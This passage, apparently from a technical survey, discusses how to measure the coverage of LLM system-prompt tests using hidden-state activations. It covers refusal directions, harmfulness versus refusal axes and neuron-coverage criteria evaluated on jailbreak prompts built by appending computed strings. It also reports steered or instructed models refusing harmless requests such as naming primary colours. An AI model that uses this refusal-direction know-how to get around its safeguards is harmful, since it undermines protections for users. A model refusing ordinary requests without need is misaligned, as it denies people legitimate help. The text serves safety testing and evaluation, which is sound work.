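Here $h(s,u)$ is the hidden state after system prompt $s$ and message $u$, and $\varnothing$ means no system prompt. *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models through Activation Steering* (2024) used the same kind of subtraction for single instructions. *Many Are My Names* (2026) applied it to role-play, with 40 neutral messages that suit an ordinary assistant and a character such as a talking dog equally well. It ran each message once with no system prompt and once with one that assigned a character.

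For coverage, the subtraction matters less than the fixed messages. The term $h(\varnothing,u)$ is the same for every system prompt, so it cancels when the tester compares two of them:

$$d(s) - d(s') = \frac{1}{|U|}\sum_{u \in U}\big[h(s,u) - h(s',u)\big].$$

The subtraction therefore doesn't change straight-line distances or the k-means cells that depend on them. It does change cosine similarities, which depend on where zero is. It also makes the length of $d(s)$ a measure of how far the system prompt moves the model from its default state. Some chat formats insert a standard system prompt when the operator supplies none, so the tester should check what that default is.

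The averaging is riskier, because it can hide a difference that appears with only a few messages. Suppose $U$ has 20 messages and only one asks about a drug dose. If A and C produce hidden states 10 units apart for that message and identical ones for the other 19, their difference vectors are only 0.5 apart. The tester can instead average the squared distances for the individual messages:

$$D(s,s') = \sqrt{\frac{1}{|U|}\sum_{u \in U}\lVert h(s,u) - h(s',u)\rVert^2}.$$

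This gives a distance of 2.2 in the example. The distance is never smaller than the one between the difference vectors. The method works with k-means if the tester joins the hidden states for all messages into one long vector, but it needs more storage and picks up more noise from messages for which the system prompt hardly matters.

*Improving Instruction-Following* found that the difference vectors for some instructions, such as one that limits the response to set options, were spread out across queries instead of forming a cluster, so a single average represents those instructions poorly. *SAIF* (2025), another method for studying instructions, keeps the internal features that activate most consistently when the instruction is present. This works well for finding an instruction's typical effect, but it would tend to discard the narrow effect that makes prompt C risky. The choice of messages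 also matters, because A and C may look almost identical under either formula if none of the messages concerns medicines.

### Which layer to read

Early layers mostly carry the wording of the text, and later layers carry more about what the model will do with it. Yoon and colleagues found little difference in early layers between inputs a model got right and inputs it got wrong. They chose the layer two-thirds of the way through the model. At half depth, the correlation between their score and the model's actual success rate was 12.5 per cent lower on average, and at one-third depth it was 38.8 per cent lower. The best layer varied by model: the score worked better with deeper layers for Gemma, while half depth worked about as well for Llama and Mistral.

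Past a certain depth, the exact choice of layer may matter little. Di Cicco (2026), in *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, used a 36-layer model's last hidden state before generation to predict whether its code would pass its tests. Across the last eight layers, the AUC on validation data stayed between 0.873 and 0.878. It was slightly lower at the very end, perhaps because the final layers are specialized for predicting the next token.

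Two-thirds depth is therefore a reasonable starting point for system prompts, although both studies predicted whether answers were correct and neither compared system prompts. A tester can try a few layers on a calibration set, pick the one that best separates prompts with different responses, and keep it fixed. The calibration set should not overlap with the prompts the tester will score, because choosing the layer that does best on the test data makes the result look better than it is. Di Cicco took the same precaution.

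### Preventing a few directions from dominating

Raw hidden states are badly scaled for measuring distance. Many models have massive activations, which *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) describes as values above 100 and at least 1,000 times the median. They occur in a few fixed dimensions and on particular tokens. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) found that a single direction held between 70 and 99.9 per cent of the variance in the middle layers of ten models. The average squared distance between two random vectors is twice the total variance, so that direction would account for the same percentage of the average squared distance, and all other differences between prompts would account for the rest.

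The problem depends on which tokens the tester includes. Delisle and Tan recalculated the share after leaving out the first token of each text:

| Model | Share of variance in the largest direction, all tokens (%) | Without the first token (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 96.7 | 3.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.6 | 2.9 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 95.7 | 91.6 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9 | 99.7 |

Reading only the last token would largely avoid the problem in the first two models but might not in the others. The result also depends on formatting. When Delisle and Tan ran Llama without its usual start marker, the share stayed at 91 per cent even after excluding the first token. A tester should therefore compute the share for the vectors that will go into the score, because figures for general text may not apply.

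Three corrections are common, each stronger than the one before:

- **Centring** subtracts the mean vector of the reference set. It leaves straight-line distances unchanged but prevents a large constant component from making all cosine similarities close to 1.
- **Scaling** also divides each dimension by its standard deviation, so that a dimension with large values no longer counts for more.
- **Whitening** rescales along the principal directions, which also removes correlations between dimensions.

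For example, suppose one dimension has a standard deviation of 100 and another has a standard deviation of 1. A and B differ by 50 in the first and 0.1 in the second, while A and C differ by 5 in the first and 4 in the second. Before scaling, B is 50 units from A and C is 6.4. After scaling, B is 0.5 from A and C is 4.0, so B, the paraphrase, is now closer to A than C is.

For whitening, Delisle and Tan use the formula

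$$y = (h - \mu)\,V\,\text{diag}\!\left((\lambda_i + \epsilon)^{-1/2}\right),$$

where $\mu$ is the mean, the columns of $V$ are the principal directions and $\lambda_i$ is the variance along direction $i$. The constant $\epsilon$, which they set to a ten-thousandth of the largest variance, limits how much whitening magnifies directions with little variation.

Whitening can make hidden states much more useful for judging similarity. Shu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *On Representation Redundancy in Large-Scale Instruction Tuning Data Selection*, used similarity to test questions to pick 70,000 training examples out of two million, and trained a model on them. The model's average score on four benchmarks was 82.58 with randomly picked examples, 82.60 with examples picked using raw last-layer hidden states, and 83.96 with examples picked using whitened hidden states. They were selecting training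 data rather than tests, but the result suggests that distances between raw hidden states can be almost useless.

Whitening can also exaggerate small differences when the calibration set is small. *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty* (2026) whitened with 600 hidden states per layer and a constant of 0.001. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, 600 vectors have no variation in at least 3,497 directions. A new prompt will usually differ slightly along those directions, and whitening with that constant would magnify the differences about 32 times, so almost any new prompt would look far from everything in the reference set. Shu and colleagues include an option to keep only the leading directions, and a tester with a few hundred reference prompts should do the same. Even then, whitening gives every remaining direction the same weight, whether or not it affects behaviour.

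The tester should compute the mean, variances and directions from the reference set or a separate calibration set, and apply them unchanged to the test prompts. Otherwise each new test would change the space, and the scores of two test sets would not be comparable.

### Removing the effect of length

System prompts range from one sentence to many pages, and length alone can make hidden states differ. It can also predict behaviour, so a measure may appear to work because it has picked up length. Di Cicco tested this with 444 programming tasks. The number of tokens in the prompt predicted success with an AUC of 0.657, and the hidden states did so with 0.881. To remove the effect of length, he fitted a straight line for each dimension $j$ of the hidden state,

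$$h_j(s) = a_j + b_j\,n(s) + r_j(s),$$

where $n(s)$ is the number of tokens, and kept only the remainder $r_j(s)$. The AUC fell to 0.842, so most of the signal did not depend on length.

This correction removes only the linear effect of length. For system prompts that range from 20 tokens to several thousand, the logarithm of the length may fit better. The correction may also remove real differences in content, because longer system prompts often contain more rules. The tester can report the score both with and without the correction. If a test set's coverage drops sharply when corrected, much of its apparent spread came from differences in length.

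Averaging over all tokens makes the confound worse. When every prompt begins with the same start marker, the marker's hidden state is identical in all of them because nothing comes before it. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) reports activation values of around 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B. If the marker's hidden state contained a value that large, it would add 80 to the average for a 100-token prompt and about 13 for a 600-token prompt. The largest difference between the two averages could then come entirely from prompt length.

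### Three ways to score

The cleaned vectors can go straight into the k-means procedure used with an external encoder. If cell $k$ holds a share $w_k$ of real deployments, a weighted version of the coverage score is

$$\text{coverage}_w = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\,\mathbb{1}[\text{cell } k \text{ contains a test prompt}].$$

The plain score gives the same weight to a cell with a handful of deployments as to one with half of them. The weighted score measures how much real use lies in the cells that the tests reach, but it barely rises when the tests cover a rare and dangerous kind of prompt. Both scores are worth reporting.

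A distance-based score avoids borders between cells. It is the share of the reference set $R$ that lies within a radius $\rho$ of some test prompt in $T$:

$$\text{coverage}_\rho = \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{s \in R}\mathbb{1}\Big[\min_{t \in T} D(s,t) \le \rho\Big].$$

The radius $\rho$ is arbitrary unless the tester has a basis for choosing it. For example, the tester can paraphrase some reference prompts, confirm that the target model's responses stay the same, and set $\rho$ so that 95 per cent of the paraphrases fall within that distance of their reference prompts. One prompt then covers another if they are about as close as two wordings of the same instructions.

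A Gaussian mixture model describes the reference set as several overlapping clouds, each with its own centre, shape and share $\pi_k$ of the prompts. For each test prompt $t$ it gives a probability $r_k(t)$ that the prompt belongs to cloud $k$, so a prompt near a border counts partly towards both sides. A simple coverage score is

$$\text{coverage}_{\text{mix}} = \sum_{k=1}^{K}\pi_k \max_{t \in T} r_k(t).$$

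Taking the maximum prevents near-duplicates from inflating the score. If the score instead used the chance that at least one test belongs to cloud $k$, treating the tests as independent, ten paraphrases with a 10 per cent probability each would appear to cover 65 per cent of it. A mixture also has more parameters than k-means, so it needs a larger reference set or fewer dimensions. As with cells, the tester should first discard prompts far from the whole reference set, in this case those with a very low density under the mixture.

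### Clotho

The most developed testing method of this kind is Clotho, which Yoon and colleagues built to find inputs that a language model will get wrong. It adapts surprise adequacy, which measures how unusual an input's activations are compared with those of the training data. *Clotho is accepted to FSE 2026* (COINSE, 2025), a note by the research group, gives two reasons why the original version does not work for language models. The training data are too large to compare against, and the model learned to predict text in general, not to do the task the tester cares about. Clotho replaces the training data with a small reference set of inputs for one task.

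1. The tester supplies about ten inputs that the model mostly handles correctly.
2. Clotho records the hidden state of the last input token at two-thirds depth and reduces it to a few principal directions, ten to begin with.
3. It fits a Gaussian mixture to the inputs that the model got right. It starts with five clouds and adjusts the numbers of clouds and directions as the data grow.
4. It picks ten more inputs. Half are those whose cloud is most uncertain, and half are those farthest from everything already chosen.
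5. The tester runs the model on these ten and marks the answers as right or wrong. Steps 3 to 5 repeat until the reference set has 500 inputs.
6. Clotho ranks all other inputs by $-\log p(h)$, where $p$ is the density of the mixture. Inputs in sparse regions come first, as the most likely to fail.

Yoon and colleagues tested Clotho on eight tasks with between 6,000 and 20,518 inputs each, using Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B. They counted an input as correct if the model got it right in more than five of ten runs. With 500 labelled inputs, on average 5.4 per cent of the total, Clotho predicted failure on the rest with an average AUC of 0.716. A simpler method that treats the reference set as a single cloud of points scored 0.655. Clotho's AUC ranged from 0.905 for Gemma on finding syntax errors in code to 0.571 for Mistral on labelling parts of speech.

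Of the 100 inputs that Clotho ranked highest, 80.4 per cent failed, compared with 73.1 per cent for the single-cloud method and about 39 per cent for random ordering. Reading the hidden states took a few minutes, while generating all the answers would have taken several days.

Yoon and colleagues also used the open models' hidden states to rank inputs for GPT-4o mini, Claude Haiku and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. The top 100 inputs contained 42.5 failures on average, compared with 18.7 in the first 100 in random order. This supports using a substitute model when the target model's hidden states are unavailable, but it does not always work. With Mistral's hidden states, the 500 highest-ranked inputs for repairing broken data files contained 7.9 failures by GPT-4o mini, while a random 500 contained 14.9.

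These results show that hidden states carry information about failures on ordinary inputs, which early work on neuron coverage mostly failed to show for its scores. But Clotho ranks inputs rather than computing a coverage score, so its top 100 could all come from one sparse region and fail for the same reason. Yoon and colleagues acknowledge that testers may prefer one example from each of several kinds of failure, and suggest drawing unlikely inputs from different clouds. Their experiments also kept the instructions fixed and varied the input, whereas someone testing system prompts varies the instructions. The tasks had clear right answers too, but there is often no clear right answer about whether a reply about opioids is safe.

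The choice of inputs in step 4 is more relevant to coverage. One way to fill a space is to always take the input farthest from those already chosen. This worked well for a task whose inputs formed many scattered groups, but for a task with one large group it mostly picked outliers, which added little to the model of ordinary inputs. Mixing the two rules gave correlations that were on average 16 per cent higher than random choice, but only 2.5 per cent higher than the farthest-input rule alone. A tester who fills coverage gaps by picking the farthest inputs will probably get some very odd system prompts among the first picks.

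### The four prompts in numbers

The pharmacy and banking prompts show how the score behaves. Suppose two directions are left after cleaning, and the reference set forms four groups with centres at (0, 0), (4, 0), (0, 4) and (4, 4). The groups hold 60, 20, 15 and 5 per cent of deployments, respectively.

| Prompt | Position | Nearest centre | Distance to centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, pharmacy | (0.2, 0.1) | (0, 0) | 0.22 |
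| B, paraphrase of A | (0.3, −0.1) | (0, 0) | 0.32 |
| C, A plus the sentence about clinicians | (3.8, 0.2) | (4, 0) | 0.28 |
| D, banking | (0.1, 3.9) | (0, 4) | 0.14 |

The prompts reach three of the four cells, so coverage is 3/4. Weighted coverage is 0.60 + 0.20 + 0.15 = 0.95. Adding ten more paraphrases of A that fall near it changes neither figure.

If an external encoder also has four cells but puts C in the same cell as A, then A, C and D score 2/4. The main problem is that A and D alone also score 2/4, so the score gives the tester no reason to include C. In activation space, leaving out C lowers coverage from 3/4 to 2/4 and weighted coverage from 0.95 to 0.75.

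If the reference prompts lie very close to their centres, the distance-based score is also 0.95 for any radius from 0.29 to 3.8. At a radius of 0.2, only the group around D counts as covered, and the score is 0.15. At 3.9, C is close enough to cover the empty group at (4, 4) as well, and the score is 1. Real system prompts are unlikely to form such separate groups, so the score will usually change more gradually with the radius.

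The number of cells matters at least as much. With fewer than four cells, k-means merges the groups whose merger adds least to the squared distances from the centres. The table's figures for eight cells are based on the assumption that each group splits in two.

| Number of cells | What happens to the groups | Cells reached by A, B, C and D | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | All four merge | 1 | 100% |
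| 2 | (0, 0) merges with (0, 4), and (4, 0) with (4, 4) | 2 | 100% |
| 3 | (0, 4) merges with (4, 4) | 3 | 100% |
| 4 | Each group has its own cell | 3 | 75% |
| 8 | Each group splits in two | 3 or 4 | 38% or 50% |

With eight cells, the result depends on whether a border falls between A and B. If it does, a mere paraphrase raises the score. Four prompts can reach at most four cells, so with 100 cells they could score at most 4 per cent.

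The tester therefore has to report the number of cells with the score, and preferably the scores for several cell counts and several random starts of k-means. Paraphrases help set an upper limit on the number of cells. If verified paraphrases often land in different cells, the cells are too small to represent differences in behaviour. Prompts like A and C help set a lower limit. If they share a cell, either the cells are too large or the space itself does not separate them.

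## Measuring spread along the refusal direction

Cells and distances in the full activation space reflect any difference between prompts that remains after cleaning, whether or not it matters for safety. A tester who mainly wants to know when the target model refuses can instead measure each prompt along a single direction, which removes most irrelevant variation. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, a difference of length $L$ in a random direction changes a prompt's position along any fixed direction by only about $L/64$. A new layout or a translation should therefore barely change the prompt's position, unless it also affects refusal.

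### Computing the direction

Let $\mu_{\text{ref}}$ be the mean hidden state over calibration prompts that the target model refuses, and $\mu_{\text{ans}}$ the mean over prompts that it answers, both at the same layer and token. The refusal direction is the difference between the two, scaled to length 1:

$$r = \frac{\mu_{\text{ref}} - \mu_{\text{ans}}}{\lVert \mu_{\text{ref}} - \mu_{\text{ans}} \rVert}.$$

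The idea comes from Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. They computed such differences from 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions in each of 13 open chat models, the largest with 72 billion parameters. When they added the difference vector to a model's hidden states, the model refused harmless requests. One model declined to list the health benefits of yoga because yoga could be dangerous. So the direction influences refusal rather than just correlating with it.

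They contrasted harmful with harmless instructions, which is nearly the same as contrasting refused with answered ones if the model refuses almost everything harmful. *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety* (2026) instead groups the hidden states by whether the model refuses, as in the formula above.

The calibration set can be small. In *RAS*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) used 11 harmful and 11 harmless prompts, and the directions from five prompt configurations had a mean cosine similarity of 0.939 in a Llama model. But if the refused prompts are longer than the answered ones, the direction will partly measure length. In *On Prompt-Driven Safeguarding for Large Language Models*, Zheng, Yin and colleagues (2024) avoided this with 100 pairs of "How to" questions. Each pair had one harmful and one harmless question built around the same verb, such as capturing a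 person and capturing a moment with a camera. The harmful questions averaged 14.0 tokens and the harmless ones 13.8.

### Binning the projections

A prompt's position along the direction is its projection,

$$p(x) = r \cdot h(x),$$

where $h(x)$ is the prompt's hidden state at the chosen layer and token. *Refusal Steering* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.835 between projections and a score for refusal confidence in an 80-billion-parameter Qwen model. That figure is for the best layer, and others did worse.

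*Just Enough Shifts* (2025) describes a needless refusal as a harmless query whose projection exceeds some threshold. If refusal works roughly like that, prompts near the threshold are especially informative, because a small change of wording or system prompt could change whether the model refuses. A coverage score can show whether a test set includes such prompts. The tester divides the range of projections in the reference set into bins of equal width and, as with cells, reports the share that contain at least one test prompt.

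Suppose the projections run from 0 to 10 and there are five bins. A test set with ten prompts at 1 and ten at 9 covers two of the bins, so its coverage is 2/5. The model readily answers the first group and firmly refuses the second, so even if it passes every test, the results don't show how it handles the cases in between. Adding one prompt each at 3, 5 and 7 raises coverage to 5/5.

Three prompts are very few for the whole borderline region, yet the score is already at its maximum. Random selection also gets close to the maximum quickly. If the five bins hold 45, 3, 4, 3 and 45 per cent of the reference prompts, 20 random prompts reach 69 per cent of the bins on average and 100 reach 98 per cent. Requiring a minimum number of prompts per bin is better. With a minimum of ten, random selection would need about 330 prompts on average to fill a given 3 per cent bin.

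The bins should have equal widths, not equal numbers of reference prompts. With the shares above, if five bins held equal numbers of prompts, four would lie entirely inside the two large groups at the ends, and all the borderline prompts would fall in the fifth. A single outlier can stretch the range, so the tester might set its ends at the 1st and 99th percentiles.

The tester can find the borderline bins by generating several responses to each prompt and computing the refusal rate in each bin. Zheng and colleagues sampled 20 responses per question for a similar purpose. If the rate jumps from almost 0 to almost 100 per cent between neighbouring bins, the bins are too wide to show the transition.

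*Understanding and Mitigating Overrefusal in LLMs* (2025) comes closest to using such a direction to choose test prompts. It examined the hidden states of two 7-billion-parameter models on OR-Bench, a benchmark of harmless prompts that models may wrongly refuse. The 80,000 prompts in the general set, which models rarely refuse, lay close to ordinary harmless prompts, while the 1,000 in the hard set lay closer to harmful ones. The paper uses this pattern to filter for harmless prompts that a model is likely to refuse. The filter selects for only one kind of failure, so it would not by itself produce a test set spread along the whole range.

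### How a system prompt moves a request

The projection of the difference vector from the previous section, $r \cdot d(s)$, is the average distance that the system prompt $s$ moves user messages along the refusal direction. Gupta and Tanwisuth found that system prompts mainly change how readily a model refuses, so one would expect them to cause shifts along this direction inside the model.

Zheng and colleagues observed such shifts when they put each of three safety prompts in front of the same questions in eight chat models of about 7 billion parameters. The prompts moved the hidden states of harmful and harmless questions in similar directions, usually partly towards refusal. They estimated the refusal direction by fitting a logistic regression to refusal rates in a space of four principal components. The effect on behaviour depended on the safety prompt. An early Mistral model complied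 with 65 per cent of the harmful questions without a safety prompt, and with 20, 31 and 55 per cent when given the three prompts. Llama 2 refused 4 per cent of the harmless questions without a safety prompt, and 21, 11 and 10 per cent with the three prompts.

These models are old, and all three prompts asked for safe behaviour, whereas most operators' instructions are about something else. An operator's prompt can have a much larger effect. In an example from *COSMIC* (2025), a system prompt tells the model to give the same refusal to every message, and the model refuses to name the three primary colours.

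The pharmacy and banking prompts show how to count such shifts. The table gives invented projections for three user messages, again with five bins from 0 to 10.

| User message | A, pharmacy | B, paraphrase of A | C, A plus the sentence about clinicians | D, banking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What time do you close? | 1.2 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| Highest opioid dose with a sedative | 5.4 | 5.6 | 1.8 | 4.6 |
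| How to forge a document | 9.1 | 9.0 | 8.2 | 9.3 |

If the tester pools all the conversations, prompt A alone reaches three of the five bins, and adding C reaches no new ones. C moves the opioid question from the middle of the range to the bottom, but the pooled score stays the same because it does not record which request falls in which bin, and the question about closing time is already in the bottom one.

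Counting bins separately for each message solves this. Let $B_T(u)$ be the bins that message $u$ reaches under the test system prompts, and $B_R(u)$ the bins it reaches under the reference system prompts. Then

$$\text{coverage}_{\text{shift}} = \frac{\sum_{u} |B_T(u) \cap B_R(u)|}{\sum_{u} |B_R(u)|}.$$

If A to D are the whole reference set, the opioid question reaches two bins and each of the other questions reaches one, for a total of four. A alone scores 3/4, A and B together also score 3/4, and A and C together score 4/4. The denominator includes only bins that the reference prompts reach, so the tester doesn't have to find a system prompt that makes the model refuse to give the closing time.

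The choice of layer could matter more when the system prompt varies. Zhong and Li (2026) found in *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* that a compliant persona can prevent refusal in late layers, after earlier layers have already computed it. A projection from an earlier layer would then still indicate refusal even though the model answers. They created the persona by editing hidden states at a late layer, so a persona that an operator describes in words may act earlier. A tester should still check that the projection predicts refusal under varied system prompts, because a layer that works with the default prompt could fail for prompts like C.

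### Separating refusal from harmfulness

Arditi and colleagues cautioned that their direction might represent "harm" or "danger" instead of refusal. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried to tell harmfulness and refusal apart in three chat models by looking at harmful requests that the models answered and harmless ones that they refused.

At the last token of the user's message, both kinds of mistake mostly grouped with other requests of the same harmfulness. At the last token of the whole input, after the markers that follow the user's message, they grouped by whether the model refused. In Llama 2, the harmfulness direction from the first position and the refusal direction from the second had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.1. For comparison, the average similarity between hidden states and the refusal direction was 0.57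 for refused requests and −0.14 for answered ones.

The harmfulness and refusal directions differ in their effects as well as their angles. Zhao and colleagues asked the models to answer "Certainly" or "No" to whether a request could cause harm. Shifting the hidden states of harmless requests along the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while shifting them along the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

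A direction computed from harmful and harmless prompts can mix harmfulness with refusal, which distorts the coverage score. Suppose harmfulness and refusal are perpendicular directions, each request measures either 0 or 10 on each, and the mixed direction gives refusal a weight of 0.8 and harmfulness a weight of 0.6. A harmful request that the model refuses then projects at 14, and a harmless one that it answers projects at 0. A harmful request that the model answers projects at 6, and a harmless one that it refuses projects at 8. These two opposite faults project close together in the middle of the range, where the tester would mistake both for borderline cases.

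*ALTSTEER* (2026) reduces the problem by using harmful prompts on both sides of the contrast, some that the model refuses and some that it answers. A tester of system prompts could also use the same message on both sides, under one system prompt where the model refuses it and another where it answers. The content of the request then largely cancels out. The calibration set would need many system prompts, or the direction might reflect the wording of only a few.

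It is also useful to record harmfulness as a second axis. Each conversation then has a harmfulness projection, taken at the end of the user's message, and a refusal projection, taken at the end of the input. Five bins on each axis make a grid of 25 cells. High harmfulness with low refusal suggests that the model is about to answer something it has recognised as harmful, and the reverse suggests a needless refusal. With prompt C, the opioid question has the same low refusal projection as the question about closing time. Its harmfulness projection should be higher, which would put the two questions in different cells even if the tester pools all messages. However, Zhao and colleagues did not vary the operator's instructions, and a sentence like the one in C might lower the harmfulness projection too.

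### One axis, several axes or a subspace

Other directions can also influence refusal. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, used optimisation to look for whole regions of them. They searched for perpendicular vectors $b_1, \dots, b_N$ such that every combination

$$\lambda_1 b_1 + \dots + \lambda_N b_N, \qquad \lambda_i \ge 0,$$

with at least one positive weight, also affects refusal. Such a region is called a cone. They found cones of up to five dimensions in all the models they tested, from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. The effect weakened as dimensions were added, and it weakened faster in smaller models.

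If refusal has several dimensions, a single axis can miss some of it. A system prompt could cause a refusal along $b_2$ while the projection on $b_1$ stays at zero, and the conversation would fall in the same bin as those the model answers. The optimisation finds directions that affect refusal when a researcher intervenes on them, but operators' system prompts may not differ along those directions. The tester can check this by projecting the reference set onto each direction, and leave out any along which the prompts barely vary.

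Perpendicular directions may not be separate mechanisms, either. Wollschläger and colleagues found that intervening on one direction could change how strongly a perpendicular one appeared in later layers. Measuring spread along both may therefore partly count the same thing twice.

In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed directions for 11 groups of prompts covering different reasons for refusing, including crime, hate speech, unqualified professional advice, incomplete questions and tasks beyond the model's abilities. In Gemma 2 9B, the cosine similarity between two of these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were almost at right angles. Safety refusals formed one cluster, and refusals due to missing information or abilities formed another.

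Yet steering the model along any of the 11 directions had a similar effect. The model refused more harmful requests and more harmless ones, in similar proportions, and the choice of direction mainly affected how it phrased the refusal. In the published comparison, the steering is so strong that most directions make the models refuse nearly everything, so their refusal rates can't differ much. Joad and colleagues report the same general trade-off at weaker settings. At least one direction was an exception. In the Qwen model, the direction for incomplete questions left both refusal rates at about 50 per cent, where they had started.

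They also found that 30 to 50 per cent of non-safety refusals remained after they removed the safety direction from the hidden states. In all three models, a direction computed from a mixture of all 11 groups influenced refusals more broadly than any single group's direction.

If the tester only wants to know whether the model refuses, a single axis is a reasonable start, provided the calibration set includes many kinds of refusal. The shared steering effect suggests that this axis would capture much of what those refusals have in common.

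If the reason for refusing matters, one axis is probably not enough. In the table of projections, the opioid question falls in the same bin under A and D, at 5.4 and 4.6, although the model responds cautiously under A and rejects the request as off-topic under D. A second axis, computed from refusals of off-topic requests, might separate them by putting A at 1.5 and D at 8.5.

Axes that overlap need a correction. If two directions have a cosine similarity of 0.5, a shift of 4 units along the first also appears as a shift of 2 units along the second, which is a whole bin in this example. The tester can remove the shared part from the second direction:

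$$r_2' = \frac{r_2 - (r_1 \cdot r_2)\,r_1}{\lVert r_2 - (r_1 \cdot r_2)\,r_1 \rVert}.$$

The number of cells also grows quickly with the number of axes. Five axes with five bins each have 25 bins if the tester scores each axis separately, but $5^5 = 3{,}125$ cells if the tester scores every combination. A few hundred tests could fill only a small part of that grid. Scoring each axis separately is manageable, but it shares a weakness with neuron coverage, since a test set could reach every bin without containing the combination that causes a fault.

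A subspace is a compromise. The tester makes the directions perpendicular, collects them as the columns of a matrix $Q$, and keeps the short vector

$$z(x) = Q^{\top} h(x).$$

The k-means and distance-based scores from the previous section also work on $z(x)$, and they need far fewer reference prompts there because $z(x)$ has a handful of dimensions, while full hidden states have thousands. The RACC coverage criteria instead use a subspace of principal components, whose axes are not refusal directions. For system prompts, a sensible subspace might contain one direction each for safety refusals, off-topic refusals and harmfulness, with others added only if the reference prompts vary along them.

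### Failures that a refusal axis misses

Many failures have nothing to do with refusal. A pharmacy assistant that gives less careful advice to customers with foreign names still answers all of them, so their conversations can have the same projection. The same applies if it states a wrong dose. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), refusals had large positive projections, while wrong answers were near zero or negative. The projection can therefore separate wrong answers from refusals, but it doesn't help the tester find wrong answers among correct ones. It also doesn't show when the model answers despite an operator's limits. If a bank forbids investment advice and the model gives it anyway, the conversation looks like any other that the model was willing to have.

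A harmful request that the model does not represent as harmful is a more serious gap, because its projection resembles that of a harmless request. Zhao and colleagues' results suggest that this is common among the harmful requests that models answer. They classified requests by whether the hidden state at the end of the user's message was closer to the harmful or the harmless group. Among the answered harmful requests, this method classified 93.9 per cent as harmful in Llama 2, but only 59.3 per cent in Llama 3 and 54.6 per cent in Qwen2. In the two newer models, more than 40 per cent of these requests looked harmless even on the harmfulness axis.

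Such requests fall in the lowest refusal bin, along with questions about closing times. A tester who focuses on borderline prompts would undersample them. The lowest bin will usually hold a large share of all conversations, so it needs its own selection method, such as choosing prompts from different cells of the full activation space.

I found no study that tests whether test sets with higher coverage along a refusal direction reveal more faults. The closest evidence comes from Huang and colleagues, who used the direction to compare models. They scored each model from 0 to 100 by how closely its hidden states for harmful prompts aligned with the refusal direction of a reference model. Across 18 variants of Llama, Gemma and Qwen models, the score had a correlation of 0.934 with the share of harmful requests each variant did not comply with. It ranked 83 per cent of the pairs of variants correctly.

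There were exceptions before the conversion to a score. One Gemma variant aligned less with the refusal direction than the official model did, but complied with only 7.6 per cent of harmful requests, compared with the official model's 23.0 per cent. More importantly, the study compares models by averaging over a fixed set of prompts, whereas a coverage score measures how prompts spread within one model. So an average projection can predict a model's refusal rate well even if spreading tests along the axis finds no more faults than choosing them at random.

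## Two experiments with coverage criteria on language models

Neuron coverage and related criteria come from work on small networks, mostly for images, so they may behave differently in a language model. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Effectiveness of Coverage Criteria for Large Language Models*, tested five of these criteria on models with up to 27 billion parameters and recommended neuron coverage. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RACC*, found that worthless tests raise scores on such criteria, and proposed six replacements based on directions in activation space. Both groups worked with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model comply with harmful requests it would normally refuse.

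### Neuron criteria on four language models

Zhou and colleagues first checked whether hidden states separate different kinds of prompt. They gave Llama-2-7b-chat four kinds of prompt, 200 of each: ordinary questions, paraphrases of those questions, harmful requests that the model should refuse, and attacks made by adding a computed string to those requests. They then ran k-means on the hidden states from blocks 4, 9, 16 and 31 of the model's 32 transformer layers, or blocks.

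Ordinary questions and their paraphrases shared a cluster at every depth. Refused requests and attacks shared a cluster in block 4 but gradually separated, and by block 31 the clusters matched three behaviours: a normal answer, a refusal and a harmful answer. A tester would want this pattern because it groups paraphrases and separates different outcomes. However, each attack contained an added string that the refused requests lacked, so the clusters may partly reflect the string rather than the model's response to it.

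Many existing criteria required too much computation or storage. Storing hidden states for 8,000 prompts took 5.2 terabytes, or about 650 megabytes per prompt. Zhou and colleagues judged k-multisection, boundary and surprise coverage too slow because all three depend on the training data. They also dropped two criteria designed for small networks, one based on paths and the other on causal links between neurons. The causal one takes hundreds of times as long to compute as neuron coverage.

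The five remaining criteria were neuron coverage, top-k coverage, NLC, top-k patterns and TensorFuzz coverage. Top-k patterns is the number of different combinations of most active neurons, and TensorFuzz coverage is the number of groups of similar activation vectors.

The main experiment used OPT-125M, Llama-2-7B-Chat, Pythia-12B and Gemma-2-27B-it. It started from a base set of 1,500 ordinary questions and added 500 paraphrases, 500 refused requests or 500 attacks. The table gives the average rise in each score over the four models, measured at the last token of the prompt in the attention layers. (Each transformer block has an attention layer, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and an MLP layer, which processes each token's vector separately.)

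| Criterion | 500 paraphrases (%) | 500 refused requests (%) | 500 attacks (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage | 3.16 | 6.23 | 15.23 |
| Top-k coverage | 7.50 | 11.31 | 17.37 |
| Top-k patterns | 33.02 | 24.58 | 32.99 |
| TensorFuzz coverage | 24.09 | 23.33 | 45.88 |
| NLC | 2.77 | 1.68 | 44.03 |

Neuron coverage rose almost five times as much for attacks as for paraphrases. The top-k patterns criterion could not distinguish the two, because almost every prompt had its own pattern. Adding 500 prompts of either kind to 1,500 therefore raised the count by about a third. The count rose less for refused requests, probably because some were duplicates. In two of the models it rose by 370, which suggests that 130 of the 500 requests were repeats.

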